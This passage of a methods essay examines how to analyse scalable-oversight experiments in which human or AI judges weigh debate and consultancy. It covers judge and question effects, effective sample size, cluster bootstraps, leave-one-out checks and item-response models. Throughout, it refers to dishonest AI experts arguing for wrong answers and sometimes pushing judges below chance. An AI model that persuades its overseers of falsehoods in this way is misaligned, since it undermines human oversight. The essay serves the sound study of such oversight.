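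Michael and colleagues offer a check in defence. They scored each decision 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then calculated the variance of these scores in each setting, among sessions on the same story, and among sessions on the same question. If the choice of question largely determined the outcome, sessions on the same question would nearly always end the same way, and the variance within questions would be much lower than the overall variance.

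| Setting | Overall variance | Within stories | Within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Human consultancy | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| AI debate | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| AI consultancy | 0.16 | 0.21 | – |

Only one figure is lower than the overall variance, and only slightly. The check makes it unlikely that the outcome depended almost entirely on the question, which is all that Michael and colleagues claim.

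It could easily have missed a smaller but still important effect. Suppose a typical question gives 86% accuracy, one that is a standard deviation harder gives 69%, and one that is a standard deviation easier gives 94%. The overall variance would then be about 0.15 and the variance within questions about 0.13. The NYU study had 1.45 human debates per question, so at most about 48 questions had more than one. An average over 48 pairs of debates would typically be off by about 0.03 by chance, which is more than the difference between those two variances.

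The model also omits debaters, and the variance checks do not cover them. In 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater did not make good use of the evidence in the story. The participants ranged from experienced competitors to researchers with no competitive background, so it probably mattered who was arguing. If a few excellent liars acted as consultants unusually often, the model would attribute their success to consultancy itself. The GPT-4 settings avoid this problem because GPT-4 is always the expert.

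The model also omits whether a consultant was honest. The NYU judges were right only about 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants. A judge who was assigned several dishonest consultants by chance would seem bad at judging consultancy, which could inflate the slope variance.

The effect of leaving out experience is harder to guess. Practice from the earlier debates should have helped participants in consultancy, but they were also new to that protocol. Experience can change how much judges benefit from help, as well as their overall accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first wave of the study to 82.7% in the third. Some of that rise may come from changes in who signed up, since the waves shared a pool of raters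 but not necessarily the same individuals. Showing people the evidence that an AI assistant had found improved their accuracy in the second wave but made no clear difference in the third. In that wave, also showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A single protocol effect estimated over months in which judges improve can therefore average together a benefit early on and none later.

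### How firm the NYU result is

The consultancy effect of −0.7 has a p-value of 0.0487, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold. These two numbers imply a 95% interval from about −1.4 to just below zero. A typical judge's accuracy in consultancy could therefore be between about 60% and nearly 86%, compared with 86% in debate. Adding almost any of the missing terms to the model could raise the p-value above 0.05.

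The result of the simple proportion test is just as fragile. The published percentages and p-value are consistent with 130 correct decisions in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. If judges had decided 129 debates correctly instead of 130, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The mixed-effects model uses the same decisions, so it isn't independent evidence.

Even so, the model is a useful check. If debate's advantage had come mainly from a different mix of judges, the estimated effect would probably have shrunk when the judge terms were added. It is −0.7, compared with about −0.6 when calculated from the raw percentages. Because of the partial pooling problem, this doesn't rule out an effect of the mix, but there is no sign of a large one. The check supports the estimated size of debate's advantage more than its statistical significance. The number of independent sessions that the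 250 human sessions are equivalent to has to be calculated separately.

### Question effects in *Confirmation bias*

*Confirmation bias* contains the most complete model of judges and questions among the oversight studies of 2025. In its second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online themselves. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4.

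The model had random effects for participants, questions and topics. It predicted the log-odds of the probability that a participant gave to the right answer, so its estimates are not directly comparable with the NYU ones, which concern right and wrong decisions. The standard deviation was 0.29 between participants and 0.85 between questions, so the variance between questions was almost nine times the variance between participants.

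This ratio is a reason to worry about the missing question term in the NYU model, but it may not apply to debate. All the participants saw the same AI answer, so a question that GPT-4 got wrong was probably hard for everyone. The shared answer may also have made the participants more alike in accuracy. Their individual accuracies had a standard deviation of only four to six percentage points, which is no more than chance would produce over 48 equally hard questions. Another ten people, who worked without any AI help, had the same average accuracy of about 73% but a standard deviation of 12 points. The best two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and recruited outside the randomised comparison, but it suggests that a protocol can change how much judge skill matters.

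The same experiment shows the danger of leaving out a random slope. The researchers compared how much participants improved with and without the AI's research questions. The mixed-effects model put the difference at −0.16, with a p-value of 0.010. A t-test, which used a single average improvement for each participant, found nearly the same difference (−0.17) but a p-value of 0.09. The model allowed participants to start at different levels but assumed that everyone in a group improved equally, so it probably overstated how much evidence the thousands of answers gave about the average improvement. The t-test was the planned main analysis, and its more cautious result is more trustworthy.

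A more complete model also needs enough data. The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* had 192 participants, who each answered four questions from a pool of 192, so each question had only about four judges. The researchers planned to include participant and question effects in seven regressions. Two failed to converge, meaning the software found no stable solution, and another two gave singular fits, in which at least one source of variation is estimated as zero or cannot be told apart from the others. The researchers reported simpler models alongside them. Adding judges does not solve these problems if each judge answers only a few questions and few judges share a question.

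### Judge effects without random slopes

Rahman and colleagues had enough sessions per person to estimate a judge effect, and their participants judged both debates and consultancies about COVID-19 claims. They fitted three mixed-effects models to the decisions, each with a random effect for the participant. None of the models had a random slope or an effect for the claim, although the 896 sessions covered only 121 claims, or about seven sessions per claim.

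The models matter most for the finding that debate helped some people more than others. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for participants with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 4.7 points for sceptics. In the combined model, this difference corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.55, which means that the factor by which debate multiplied the odds of being right was about one and a half times as large for the mainstream group. The 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 2.74, so the data are also compatible with no difference or with a slightly larger benefit for sceptics. Random slopes would allow people with the same views to respond differently to debate, and would probably widen the interval. The study's evidence that debate helps overall is much stronger than its evidence that the benefit depends on a judge's beliefs.

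Jain and colleagues varied the terms in their models by question. To compare human and AI ratings on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, they included a random effect for the conversation each sentence came from. Human ratings of these sentences were more accurate by 0.51 in log-odds (p = 0.006). The researchers also used only the first 28 or 42 ratings from each person to limit the influence of fast workers. This cap is easy to understand, but it discards data that a model with judge effects could use.

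The main comparison had ten conditions, with about 72 people in each, and each person worked under only one. This design prevents people from carrying habits over from one kind of help to another, but it also makes random slopes impossible to estimate, because no individual's accuracy can be compared across kinds of help.

### Judges and papers in research assessment

A much larger dataset from outside AI oversight shows that ratings can depend more on the judge than on what is being judged. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings from H1 Connect, a website on which invited experts recommend published biomedical papers. The 12,649 experts rated 193,128 papers as good, very good or exceptional.

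The first model had random effects for paper and judge. Differences between judges explained 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers explained 18%. Adding the journal to the model reduced the paper's share to 10% but hardly changed the judge's share. This suggests that journals differed in the quality of their papers, and that judges did not simply favour particular journals.

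They then added random slopes, which let each judge give more or less weight to each of six factors. The researchers had condensed these factors from labels that experts can attach to a paper, such as "new finding" or "good for teaching". Judges now accounted for 61% of the variance, mostly through the slopes, while papers and journals together accounted for only 7%. As a check, the researchers shuffled the factors between ratings at random. The share explained by the slopes fell from 49% to 0.6%, so the slopes had picked up a real pattern.

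The pattern's meaning is less certain because the expert who rates a paper also chooses its labels. One judge may use "new finding" only for outstanding papers, while another uses it for nearly everything. The model's slopes for the two judges would then differ even if both valued novelty equally. The simpler comparison of 26% and 18% doesn't have this weakness.

If a judge has rated only one paper, it is hard to tell whether a high rating came from a generous judge, a good paper or chance. Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 76,000 ratings, keeping only papers with at least two judges who had each rated at least two papers. The variance in judges' overall severity fell, although judges still accounted for more variance than papers did. The researchers suggest that having little data on one-time judges had inflated the original estimate, but also that experienced reviewers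 may have come to share similar standards.

These percentages do not apply to debate experiments. H1 Connect has no answer key, so a judge's random effect measures how generously the judge rates, not how skilled the judge is. The experts also chose which papers to recommend, so most weak papers are missing and the rest are more alike. An oversight experiment can avoid the single-rating problem by assigning several questions to each judge and several judges to each question. If every participant judges only one session, no model can separate a judge's skill from the luck of that session.

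## How many judges a result rests on, and its margin of error

Two debates decided by the same judge provide less evidence about how well debate works than two decided by different judges, because a strong judge is likely to get both right and a weak judge is more likely to get both wrong. At most 19 people judged the 154 human debates at NYU, so the 84% accuracy has a wider margin of error than a formula for independent sessions gives.

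The number of independent observations that 154 sessions provide depends on how much the judges differ in skill. If all 19 judges were equally skilled, it wouldn't matter who decided each debate, and the sessions would count as 154 observations. If each judge were either always right or always wrong, a judge's later sessions would add no information about their skill after the first, and the sessions would count as only 19 observations.

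### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation places a study between these extremes. It is the share of total variance that lies between judges:

intraclass correlation = judge variance / (judge variance + 3.29)

The 3.29 comes from another way of describing the log-odds model. In this version, each session has a hidden score equal to the judge's log-odds plus random noise, and the judge is right whenever the score is above zero. The model implies that the noise has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

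The NYU mixed-effects model estimated the judge variance in human debate at 0.2, so the correlation is 0.2 / 3.49, or 0.057. About 6% of the variation between sessions comes from who is judging, and the rest comes from other factors, including the question, the debaters and luck.

### Effective sample size

Even a small correlation matters when each judge decides many sessions. The design effect is the factor by which it increases the variance of an estimate. If every judge has *m* sessions and ρ is the intraclass correlation:

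design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of sessions divided by the design effect. If all 19 NYU participants had shared the 154 debates equally, *m* would be 8.1 and the design effect 1.41, so the debates would count as about 109 independent ones.

Equal sharing is only an assumption, and it did not hold exactly. Michael and colleagues report that the two most accurate judges decided 36 debates between them, more than twice the average workload. For unequal workloads the formula becomes:

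design effect = 1 + (*m* × (1 + CV²) − 1) × ρ

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the judges' workloads divided by their mean. It would be about 1 if four judges decided 24 debates each and the other 15 decided about four each. The 154 debates would then have an effective sample size of about 82. Even if all the NYU judges except the two busy ones shared their debates equally, the CV would be about 0.4 and the effective sample size about 103.

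These figures overstate the loss when the result is a percentage of correct decisions. The formula with 3.29 assumes researchers can see each session's hidden score, but they see only whether the judge was right. At around 85% accuracy, most decisions are right whoever makes them, and a judge variance of 0.2 produces a correlation of only about 0.025 between right-or-wrong outcomes. The table compares the two versions, with the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 84% in brackets.

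| How judges share 154 debates | Effective size, correlation 0.057 | Effective size, correlation 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 154 judges, one each | 154 (±5.8 points) | 154 (±5.8 points) |
| 19 judges, equally | 109 (±6.9) | 131 (±6.3) |
| 19 judges, CV of 1 | 82 (±7.9) | 112 (±6.8) |
| 5 judges, equally | 57 (±9.5) | 88 (±7.7) |

The right-hand column is more accurate for the NYU headline figure. The log-odds version is convenient because it doesn't depend on how often judges are right, and it is conservative.

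The loss can be much larger in other settings. For AI consultancy, the model's total variance between judges is 3.0, which gives a correlation of 0.48 between sessions by the same judge on the log-odds scale. The 76 sessions would then count as about 31 independent sessions, even if every judge did the same number.

### Why more sessions cannot replace more judges

If the NYU team had kept the same 19 judges and run thousands more debates, they would know each judge's accuracy almost exactly, but they still wouldn't know whether another 19 people would do as well. The effective sample size therefore can't exceed the number of judges divided by the correlation, however many sessions they judge. On the log-odds scale, this limit is about 330 independent sessions for 19 judges and about 87 for five. With the lower correlation of 0.025, the limits are about 760 and 200.

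Khan and colleagues' 21 human judges decided about 23 debates each, which gave their study three times as many human debates as the NYU study. If judges' skill varied by the same amount in both studies, those debates provided only two to two and a half times as much information. Carro and colleagues' 507 participants judged one session each, so their study lost no precision from having the same person judge repeatedly.

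A team limited to 154 sessions gets a more precise accuracy figure from 50 judges than from 19, because the effective sample size rises from 109 to about 138 on the log-odds scale. But training 50 people costs more, and each gets less practice.

### When the same judges try both protocols

The effective sample sizes above are for the accuracy of a single protocol. They don't apply to the gap between two protocols if the same people judge both, because a skilled judge raises the accuracy of both.

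Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain this with an imaginary pet-food trial. Seven cats eat 56 meals, 28 of each of two recipes. This gives less information about cats in general than a trial with 56 different cats would. Every cat tries both recipes, so a cat with a large appetite eats more of both and its appetite cancels out of the comparison, but a cat's preference for one recipe doesn't.

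A judge's overall skill corresponds to the appetite, and the random slope to the preference. If judges have equal workloads, the uncertainty in the gap is roughly:

variance of the gap = (slope variance + noise in one judge's own gap) / number of judges

The NYU slope variance for human consultancy is 0.3. Each judge had about eight debates and five consultancies, so chance adds a variance of about 2.1 to one judge's own gap between the two, measured in log-odds. Dividing the total variance of 2.4 by the 19 judges gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.35 for the average gap. The published effect of −0.7 and its p-value imply almost the same standard error.

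Most of this uncertainty comes from having few sessions per judge, not from differences in how much judges benefit from debate. With unlimited sessions per judge, the standard error would fall to 0.13 for 19 judges but only to 0.24 for five. The 95% margin of error for five judges would then be about 0.7, as large as the effect.

This calculation is possible only because the NYU model includes random slopes. In simulations, Barr and colleagues found that models without random slopes can produce very high false-positive rates when people respond differently to a treatment. Including the slopes reduces statistical power only slightly, even when people all respond alike.

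### Margins of error that allow for repeat judges

The formulas above need an estimate of the variance between judges. Cluster-robust standard errors avoid this by using the judges' records directly. For each judge, the researcher takes the number of correct decisions, *c*ⱼ, and subtracts the number expected if the judge had the pooled accuracy *p* over *n*ⱼ sessions. With *N* sessions in total:

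standard error² = Σ(*c*ⱼ − *n*ⱼ*p*)² / *N*²

If one judge's sessions are unrelated, lucky and unlucky decisions tend to cancel when summed, before the sum is squared. An unusually good judge's results mostly deviate from the average in the same direction, so the deviations add up and the standard error grows.

The two most accurate NYU judges were right in all 36 of their debates, whereas at the pooled accuracy they would have been right in about 30. They add at least 16 to the sum of squares. If all 154 sessions were independent, the expected sum for all judges would be about 20. The best two judges in any group will look unusual, so this doesn't show that the NYU sessions were strongly correlated. But it does show how much the estimated margin of error can depend on two people who judged many debates.

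With few judges, cluster-robust standard errors are usually too small, because the formula compares each judge's results with an average that those results helped determine. Researchers can correct for part of this by multiplying the squared standard error by *J* / (*J* − 1), where *J* is the number of judges, and by replacing the usual multiplier for the 95% margin of error, 1.96, with a larger one. The larger multiplier should be about 2.10 for 19 judges and 2.78 for five. These corrections work less well if a few judges have most of the sessions.

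Resampling whole judges, also called a cluster bootstrap, gives a margin of error without a formula for the standard error. A computer draws 19 judges at random from the original 19, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result using all the sessions of each judge drawn. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. When comparing protocols, it keeps each judge's debates and consultancies together, so the range also reflects how much the difference between protocols varies from judge to judge. Resampling individual sessions would wrongly treat sessions with the same judge as independent.

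The bootstrap also fails with few judges. Resampling five judges gives only 126 different combinations, and none contains anyone less skilled than the worst of the five. The resulting range for a simple average of the judges' accuracies is typically over a third too narrow with five judges, but only about 9% too narrow with 19.

### Leaving out one judge at a time

A simpler check is to recalculate the result leaving out each judge in turn. This shows whether the conclusion depends on any one person.

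Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) did this with a panel of AI judges in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. Two teams of AI agents each wrote a business report on 43 laptops. One team's manager could send work back for revision, while the other's could only comment. Five AI models then rated every report from 1 to 5 for clarity and usefulness. There was no answer key, so the study measured the judges' opinions rather than their accuracy, but the check works the same way.

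The table shows how much higher the team without revision powers scored.

| Judge left out | Clarity gap | p-value | Usefulness gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0.030 | 0.094 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.125 | 0.012 | 0.093 | 0.016 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.078 | 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.007 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| GLM-5 | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.008 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.016 |

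The usefulness result holds when any one judge is removed. The clarity result loses significance if Gemini, Qwen or GLM is removed, and GPT-5.4 slightly favored the other team on clarity. Agachan and colleagues therefore present usefulness as their robust finding and call the clarity result fragile.

The p-values in the table treat the laptops as the sample and the remaining judges as given. They indicate whether the same panel would probably favour the same team on other laptops, but not whether other judges would agree. The spread of the five leave-one-out gaps can help with that second question through a calculation called the jackknife:

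standard error² = (*J* − 1) / *J* × Σ(gap without judge *j* − mean of these gaps)²

This gives a standard error of 0.042 for clarity, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors from zero. With five judges, it would need to be 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, so this panel is weak evidence that other AI judges would agree. For usefulness, the standard error is 0.013 and the gap is about seven standard errors from zero. These calculations leave out the uncertainty from having only 43 laptops, and they assume that the five models are typical of AI judges.

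People may not share the panel's preferences. Two human raters compared the reports for 20 of the laptops. One preferred the report from the team without revision powers in 14 of 20 cases, and the other preferred it in 7 of 19, excluding a tie. With only one of these raters, the result could have favoured either team, depending on which rater was used.

When judges have unequal workloads, leaving out a busy one removes many sessions, which can raise the p-value even if the estimate barely changes. The change in the estimate is therefore more informative than the change in the p-value. Without the two NYU judges who had perfect scores, pooled accuracy in human debate would be about 80% instead of 84%. But removing the top scorers always lowers an average, and a fair comparison with consultancy would also have to leave out their consultancy sessions. Dropping one judge at a time could miss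 the pair's combined effect, because the other judge would still be included.

### These judges or judges in general

If a researcher treats the judges in a study as fixed, the conclusion applies only to those people, though it can cover how they would judge new questions. Treating them as random extends the conclusion to similar judges, but the margin of error must then be wider because a different group might have done better or worse.

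The classic argument for making this choice carefully comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark. As Barr and colleagues recount, he pointed out in 1973 that analyses of language experiments allowed for differences between participants but not between the words they read. Suppose that people recognise 20 verbs faster than 20 nouns. Testing hundreds of people can establish this for those 40 words, but the verbs may have been easy ones. To support a conclusion about verbs and nouns in general, the analysis has to treat the words, as well as the people, as a sample.

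*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) simulated experiments with no true effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only between participants, or only between words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. However, Clark's proposed test was too conservative when words differed little or when participants responded alike, so it could miss real effects.

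An oversight experiment has two sources of sampling error, its judges and its questions. Resampling only the judges does not account for the chance that other questions would be harder.

Radiologists deal with both samples in multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several readers interpret images from many patients. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration required this design for evaluating imaging products before they went on sale. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe three possible analyses, which carry over easily to judges and questions:

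| Judges | Questions | The conclusion applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Similar judges and similar questions |
| Fixed | Random | These judges on similar questions |
| Random | Fixed | Similar judges on these questions |

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about readers in general. Their worked example starts from a study in which five radiologists compared two kinds of MRI scan. A new study with six readers would need 170 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in diagnostic performance, and one with five readers would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Treating the readers as fixed considerably reduces the number of patients needed, but only because the study no longer has to show that other readers would benefit.

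Many studies fall near the lower end of this range. The data sets covered by *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* had between two and 18 readers, with a median of 5.5. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* used four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents. It included more residents because the researchers expected them to differ most from one another. An oversight team could likewise recruit more novices than veterans if novices vary more in skill.

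In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers rated image quality, and the researchers treated them as fixed because there were so few. When they repeated the analysis treating the observers as random, the intervals widened and two differences at the full radiation dose were no longer significant. Hillis and Schartz suggest treating readers as fixed when a study has fewer than four. That is reasonable as long as the researchers limit their conclusion to those readers, but having few judges is no reason to assume that others would agree with them.

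Oversight experiments can't copy the radiologists' design completely. A radiologist can interpret the same scan with two methods, usually at least a month apart to reduce the effect of memory, but a judge who has learned the answer after a debate can't fairly judge the same question in a consultancy. Each judge therefore needs different questions for each protocol, and researchers have to balance those questions across the group.

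Treating judges as a random effect also doesn't make them representative. Nearly all the NYU participants were university debaters or members of the research team, so the mixed-effects model provides no margin of error for people with no debating experience, whose average skill could be well outside the range it predicts.

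## Item-response models of judge skill

An item-response model jointly estimates each judge's skill and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong decisions. Test designers developed these models for exams, where they call the questions items. Researchers can use the models to compare judges who decided different sets of questions, as long as the sets overlap enough. In most oversight experiments, however, each person judges too few sessions for the scores to rank individuals reliably.

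### The Rasch model

The simplest item-response model, the Rasch model, has one number for each judge and one for each question:

log-odds = θⱼ − *b*ᵢ

θⱼ is the skill of judge *j* and *b*ᵢ is the difficulty of question *i*. Both are on the log-odds scale, so a judge whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. The table shows invented values for Tom and Ines.

| Question difficulty | Tom (skill 0.5) | Ines (skill 2.0) |
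|---|---|---|
| −1 (easy) | 82% | 95% |
| 0 | 62% | 88% |
| 1 (hard) | 38% | 73% |

If Tom judged only easy questions and Ines only hard ones, his accuracy would be nine points higher than hers even though she is better on every question. The Rasch model can correct for this if it has good estimates of each question's difficulty.

Tom does worse than a coin toss on hard questions. Models for multiple-choice exams often include a floor for guessing, which would be 50% for questions with two answers. A floor makes less sense in an oversight experiment, because a persuasive dishonest expert can push a judge's accuracy below 50%.

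Only the difference between skill and difficulty affects the prediction. Adding 1 to every skill and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction, so researchers have to fix the zero point, usually by setting the average difficulty to zero.

If the researcher treats skills and difficulties as random draws, the Rasch model is a mixed-effects model with a judge effect and a question effect, closely related to the models used to compare protocols. A judge's skill is the intercept plus the judge effect (β₀ + uⱼ), and a question's difficulty is the question effect with the sign reversed. The main difference is that a researcher comparing protocols includes judge effects so that differences between judges don't distort the comparison, whereas in an item-response analysis the judges' individual scores are often the main result.

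When all judges answer the same questions under the same conditions, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as a count of their right answers. It improves on the count only when judges have answered different questions or worked under different conditions.

### Questions that reveal more about skill

The Rasch model assumes that extra skill helps equally on every question. A more flexible version, the two-parameter model, gives each question a discrimination, *a*ᵢ:

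log-odds = *a*ᵢ × (θⱼ − *b*ᵢ)

If two judges' skills differ by 1, their log-odds of a correct answer differ by 2 on a question with a discrimination of 2, but by only 0.5 on a question with a discrimination of 0.5. A debate question might discriminate strongly if the decisive quotation comes out only when the judge asks for it, and weakly if the outcome depends mostly on which debater happens to find the right passage.

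A question's discrimination can be negative, meaning that better judges are marked wrong on it more often than weaker ones. This is a sign that the official answer may be wrong. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the human debates that judges got wrong, or about three of 24, to bad questions.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the two-parameter model to AI judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. The quality of the evaluated text takes the place of skill, and the "items" are different versions of the judge's prompt, such as a paraphrase or a version with typing errors. A reliable AI judge should measure the same quality whichever version it receives. The study also shows that the two-parameter scale has no natural unit. Doubling all the qualities and difficulties while halving the discriminations leaves every prediction unchanged, so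 researchers have to fix the unit as well as the zero point.

The two-parameter model requires more data because it estimates a separate discrimination for each question. The human test by Khan and colleagues had about 20 decisions per question, which is probably too few. The model also multiplies two unknown quantities, so ordinary mixed-effects software cannot fit it.

### Adding debaters and protocols

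Many-facet models add terms for anything else that makes a decision easier or harder. For an oversight experiment, a natural version is:

log-odds = skill − difficulty + honest expert − dishonest expert − protocol

The expert terms work as in the mixed-effects model, and the protocol term is zero for debate and positive for a protocol that makes judging harder. In a hypothetical debate, the judge's skill is 2.0, the question's difficulty is 0.5, the honest debater's strength is 0.3 and the dishonest debater's is 0.8. The log-odds are 1.0, so the judge has a 73% chance of being right. If the debaters swap sides, the log-odds rise to 2.0 and the chance to 88%. A judge who often faced strong dishonest debaters could therefore look much less skilled than one who didn't.

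In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, five AI judges graded the models' answers, and the analysis included a term for each judge's leniency. The judges' leniency differed by up to 1.10 in log-odds, so a model that scored 50% with the strictest judge could score 75% with the most lenient. However, the judges ranked the models in almost the same order. Once the researchers had estimated each judge's leniency, a single judge could score a new model almost as accurately as the whole panel, with an average error of about 0.13.

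A single number is unlikely to describe a debater's strength. Khan and colleagues measured the persuasiveness of AI debaters with Elo ratings, which work much like a Rasch model. The log-odds that one debater beats another depend on the difference between their ratings, with a 100-point difference corresponding to log-odds of about 0.58. In a tournament between 20 versions of four language models, the same debater usually had a higher rating when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. A many-facet model should therefore give each expert two strengths, one for honest and one for dishonest arguments.

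A debater's strength also depends on the judge. Debaters' ratings were more spread out with stronger AI judges, which means that differences between debaters affected these judges' decisions more. In the two-parameter model, this corresponds to each judge having its own discrimination. Human and AI judges may also disagree on which debaters are persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters with human judges and got very similar results, although AI judges had rated the debaters 139 points apart. Researchers who adjust human judges' scores for debater strength should therefore estimate that strength from human judges' decisions.

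### Why judges have to share questions

Suppose Tom judges questions 1 to 10 and gets six right, while Ines judges questions 11 to 20 and gets nine right. Ines may be more skilled, or her questions may have been easier, and the data fit both explanations equally well. Psychometricians solve this by linking, which means having different people answer some of the same questions. Judges can also be linked indirectly. If a third judge answers some of Tom's questions and some of Ines's, the model can compare all three.

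Without assumptions about the questions, a question that only one judge has decided provides no information about skill, because the model can fit any result by setting the question's difficulty low or high enough. For the same reason, a question that two judges have decided helps to rank them only if one was right and the other wrong.

The NYU data are poorly linked in this sense. The 154 human debates covered about 106 questions, or 1.45 debates per question. A Rasch model would have to estimate about 125 skills and difficulties from 154 right-or-wrong decisions. If no question had more than two debates, 48 questions had a pair of decisions. At 84% accuracy, two judges get different results on the same question about 27% of the time, so only about 13 of these pairs would help. Linking 19 judges takes at least 18 comparisons, so the human debates alone probably couldn't place everyone on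 the same scale.

Treating question difficulties as random draws makes questions with a single debate useful again, but it assumes that every judge's questions were about equally hard on average. That assumption is reasonable if the researchers assigned questions without regard to who was judging. At NYU, the participants and their availability changed over the months, so judges active in one period may have had harder questions than judges active in another.

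Khan and colleagues had much better links. They assigned the same batch of 47 test questions to all 21 judges and used Latin squares to vary the protocol. The four protocols were static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. Judges read a finished transcript in the static versions and could comment between rounds in the interactive ones. The table shows a simple Latin square for four questions.

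| Judge | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy |
| 2 | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate |
| 3 | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy |
| 4 | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate |

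Each judge uses every protocol but sees each question only once. Each question appears under every protocol, so an easy question can't favour one protocol or one judge. In the real test, each judge had about 12 questions per protocol, and each question received four to eight decisions under each protocol.

The AI experts produced a new transcript for every session, so two judges with the same question and protocol read different debates. If one of them answered incorrectly, the cause may have been a weak judge or an unusually poor transcript. Khan and colleagues found that combining several judges' votes on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This would have been impossible if the judges had all got the same few questions wrong. But as they acknowledge, combining votes may have cancelled out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.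 Showing the same transcript to several judges would separate the judges' mistakes from the debaters', at least in the static protocols.

### How reliable one judge's score is

Even with perfect links, a judge's score is uncertain because it rests on a limited number of sessions. If the difficulties are known, and the judge has about the same chance *p* of being right in each of *n* sessions, the standard error of the judge's skill is roughly:

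standard error = 1 / √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

At 84% accuracy, the typical error in a judge's score is 0.86 after 10 sessions and 0.40 after 47. In the NYU model, the estimated standard deviation of skill between judges in human debate was only about 0.45. With 10 sessions, the typical error is almost twice as large as the typical difference between a judge and the average.

Reliability expresses this as the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in skill:

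reliability = skill variance / (skill variance + standard error²)

This formula also gives the weight of a judge's own record in partial pooling. The last column of the table shows the chance that the more skilled of two randomly picked judges has the higher score.

| Sessions per judge | Standard error | Reliability | Chance of ranking two judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 65% |
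| 47 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 77% |
| 158 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 86% |

A ranking of two judges based on 10 sessions is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Test designers usually want a reliability of at least 0.8 before they use scores to make decisions about individuals. Reaching that would take about 150 sessions per judge, nearly as many as the 154 human debates in the whole NYU study.

The row for 47 sessions approximates the test by Khan and colleagues, whose judges were right in 83% of their 953 decisions. The row probably overestimates reliability for that study. The 47 sessions cover debate and consultancy, and a judge who is good at one may not be equally good at the other. With only the 23 or so debates, at 88% accuracy, reliability falls to about 0.33. Khan and colleagues had also removed the weakest of their original 30 recruits, so the remaining judges probably differed less in skill,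 which lowers reliability further.

Before the test, the same judges made 2,362 decisions in seven smaller experiments, which brings the total to about 158 per judge. This would be enough for a reliability of about 0.8 if each judge's skill stayed constant and skill varied between judges as much as it did at NYU. However, the debaters and their instructions changed between these experiments, so the model would need terms for those changes.

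Harder sessions give more information about skill, because strong judges and slightly weaker ones are both nearly always right in easy sessions. If sessions were hard enough to lower accuracy to 65%, the standard error for 47 sessions would fall from 0.40 to 0.31, and the reliability would rise to about 0.68. The difficulty would have to come from the judgement the questions require, because ambiguous questions or wrong official answers would lower accuracy without revealing skill.

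### Two perfect records

Michael and colleagues cite two results as evidence that judges vary in skill. The top two judges had a perfect record over 36 human debates, and each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

An average judge can easily have a perfect record over a few debates. Someone with an 84% chance of being right each time will get eight out of eight about 25% of the time (0.84⁸), and 18 out of 18 about 4% of the time (0.84¹⁸). If the top two judges each decided 18 of their 36 debates, both records are unusual for an average judge, but if one decided 28 and the other eight, the record of eight is not. Readers should be able to check the split in the released dataset.

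These probabilities apply to judges chosen before anyone has seen the results, but these two judges stand out because of their results. Among 19 equally skilled judges with eight debates each, about five would have perfect records by luck. Even with 18 debates each, there would be a 57% chance that at least one judge had a perfect record.

Two average judges chosen in advance would have about a 0.2% chance of getting all 36 debates right, however the debates were split between them. A perfect pair is much less surprising among the 171 possible pairs of 19 judges, but few of those pairs can have judged as many as 36 debates. The two judges are therefore probably better than average, though perhaps not by much. Using the NYU estimates of average skill and its spread, partial pooling gives an estimated accuracy of about 90% for a judge with 18 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 86% for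 a typical judge.

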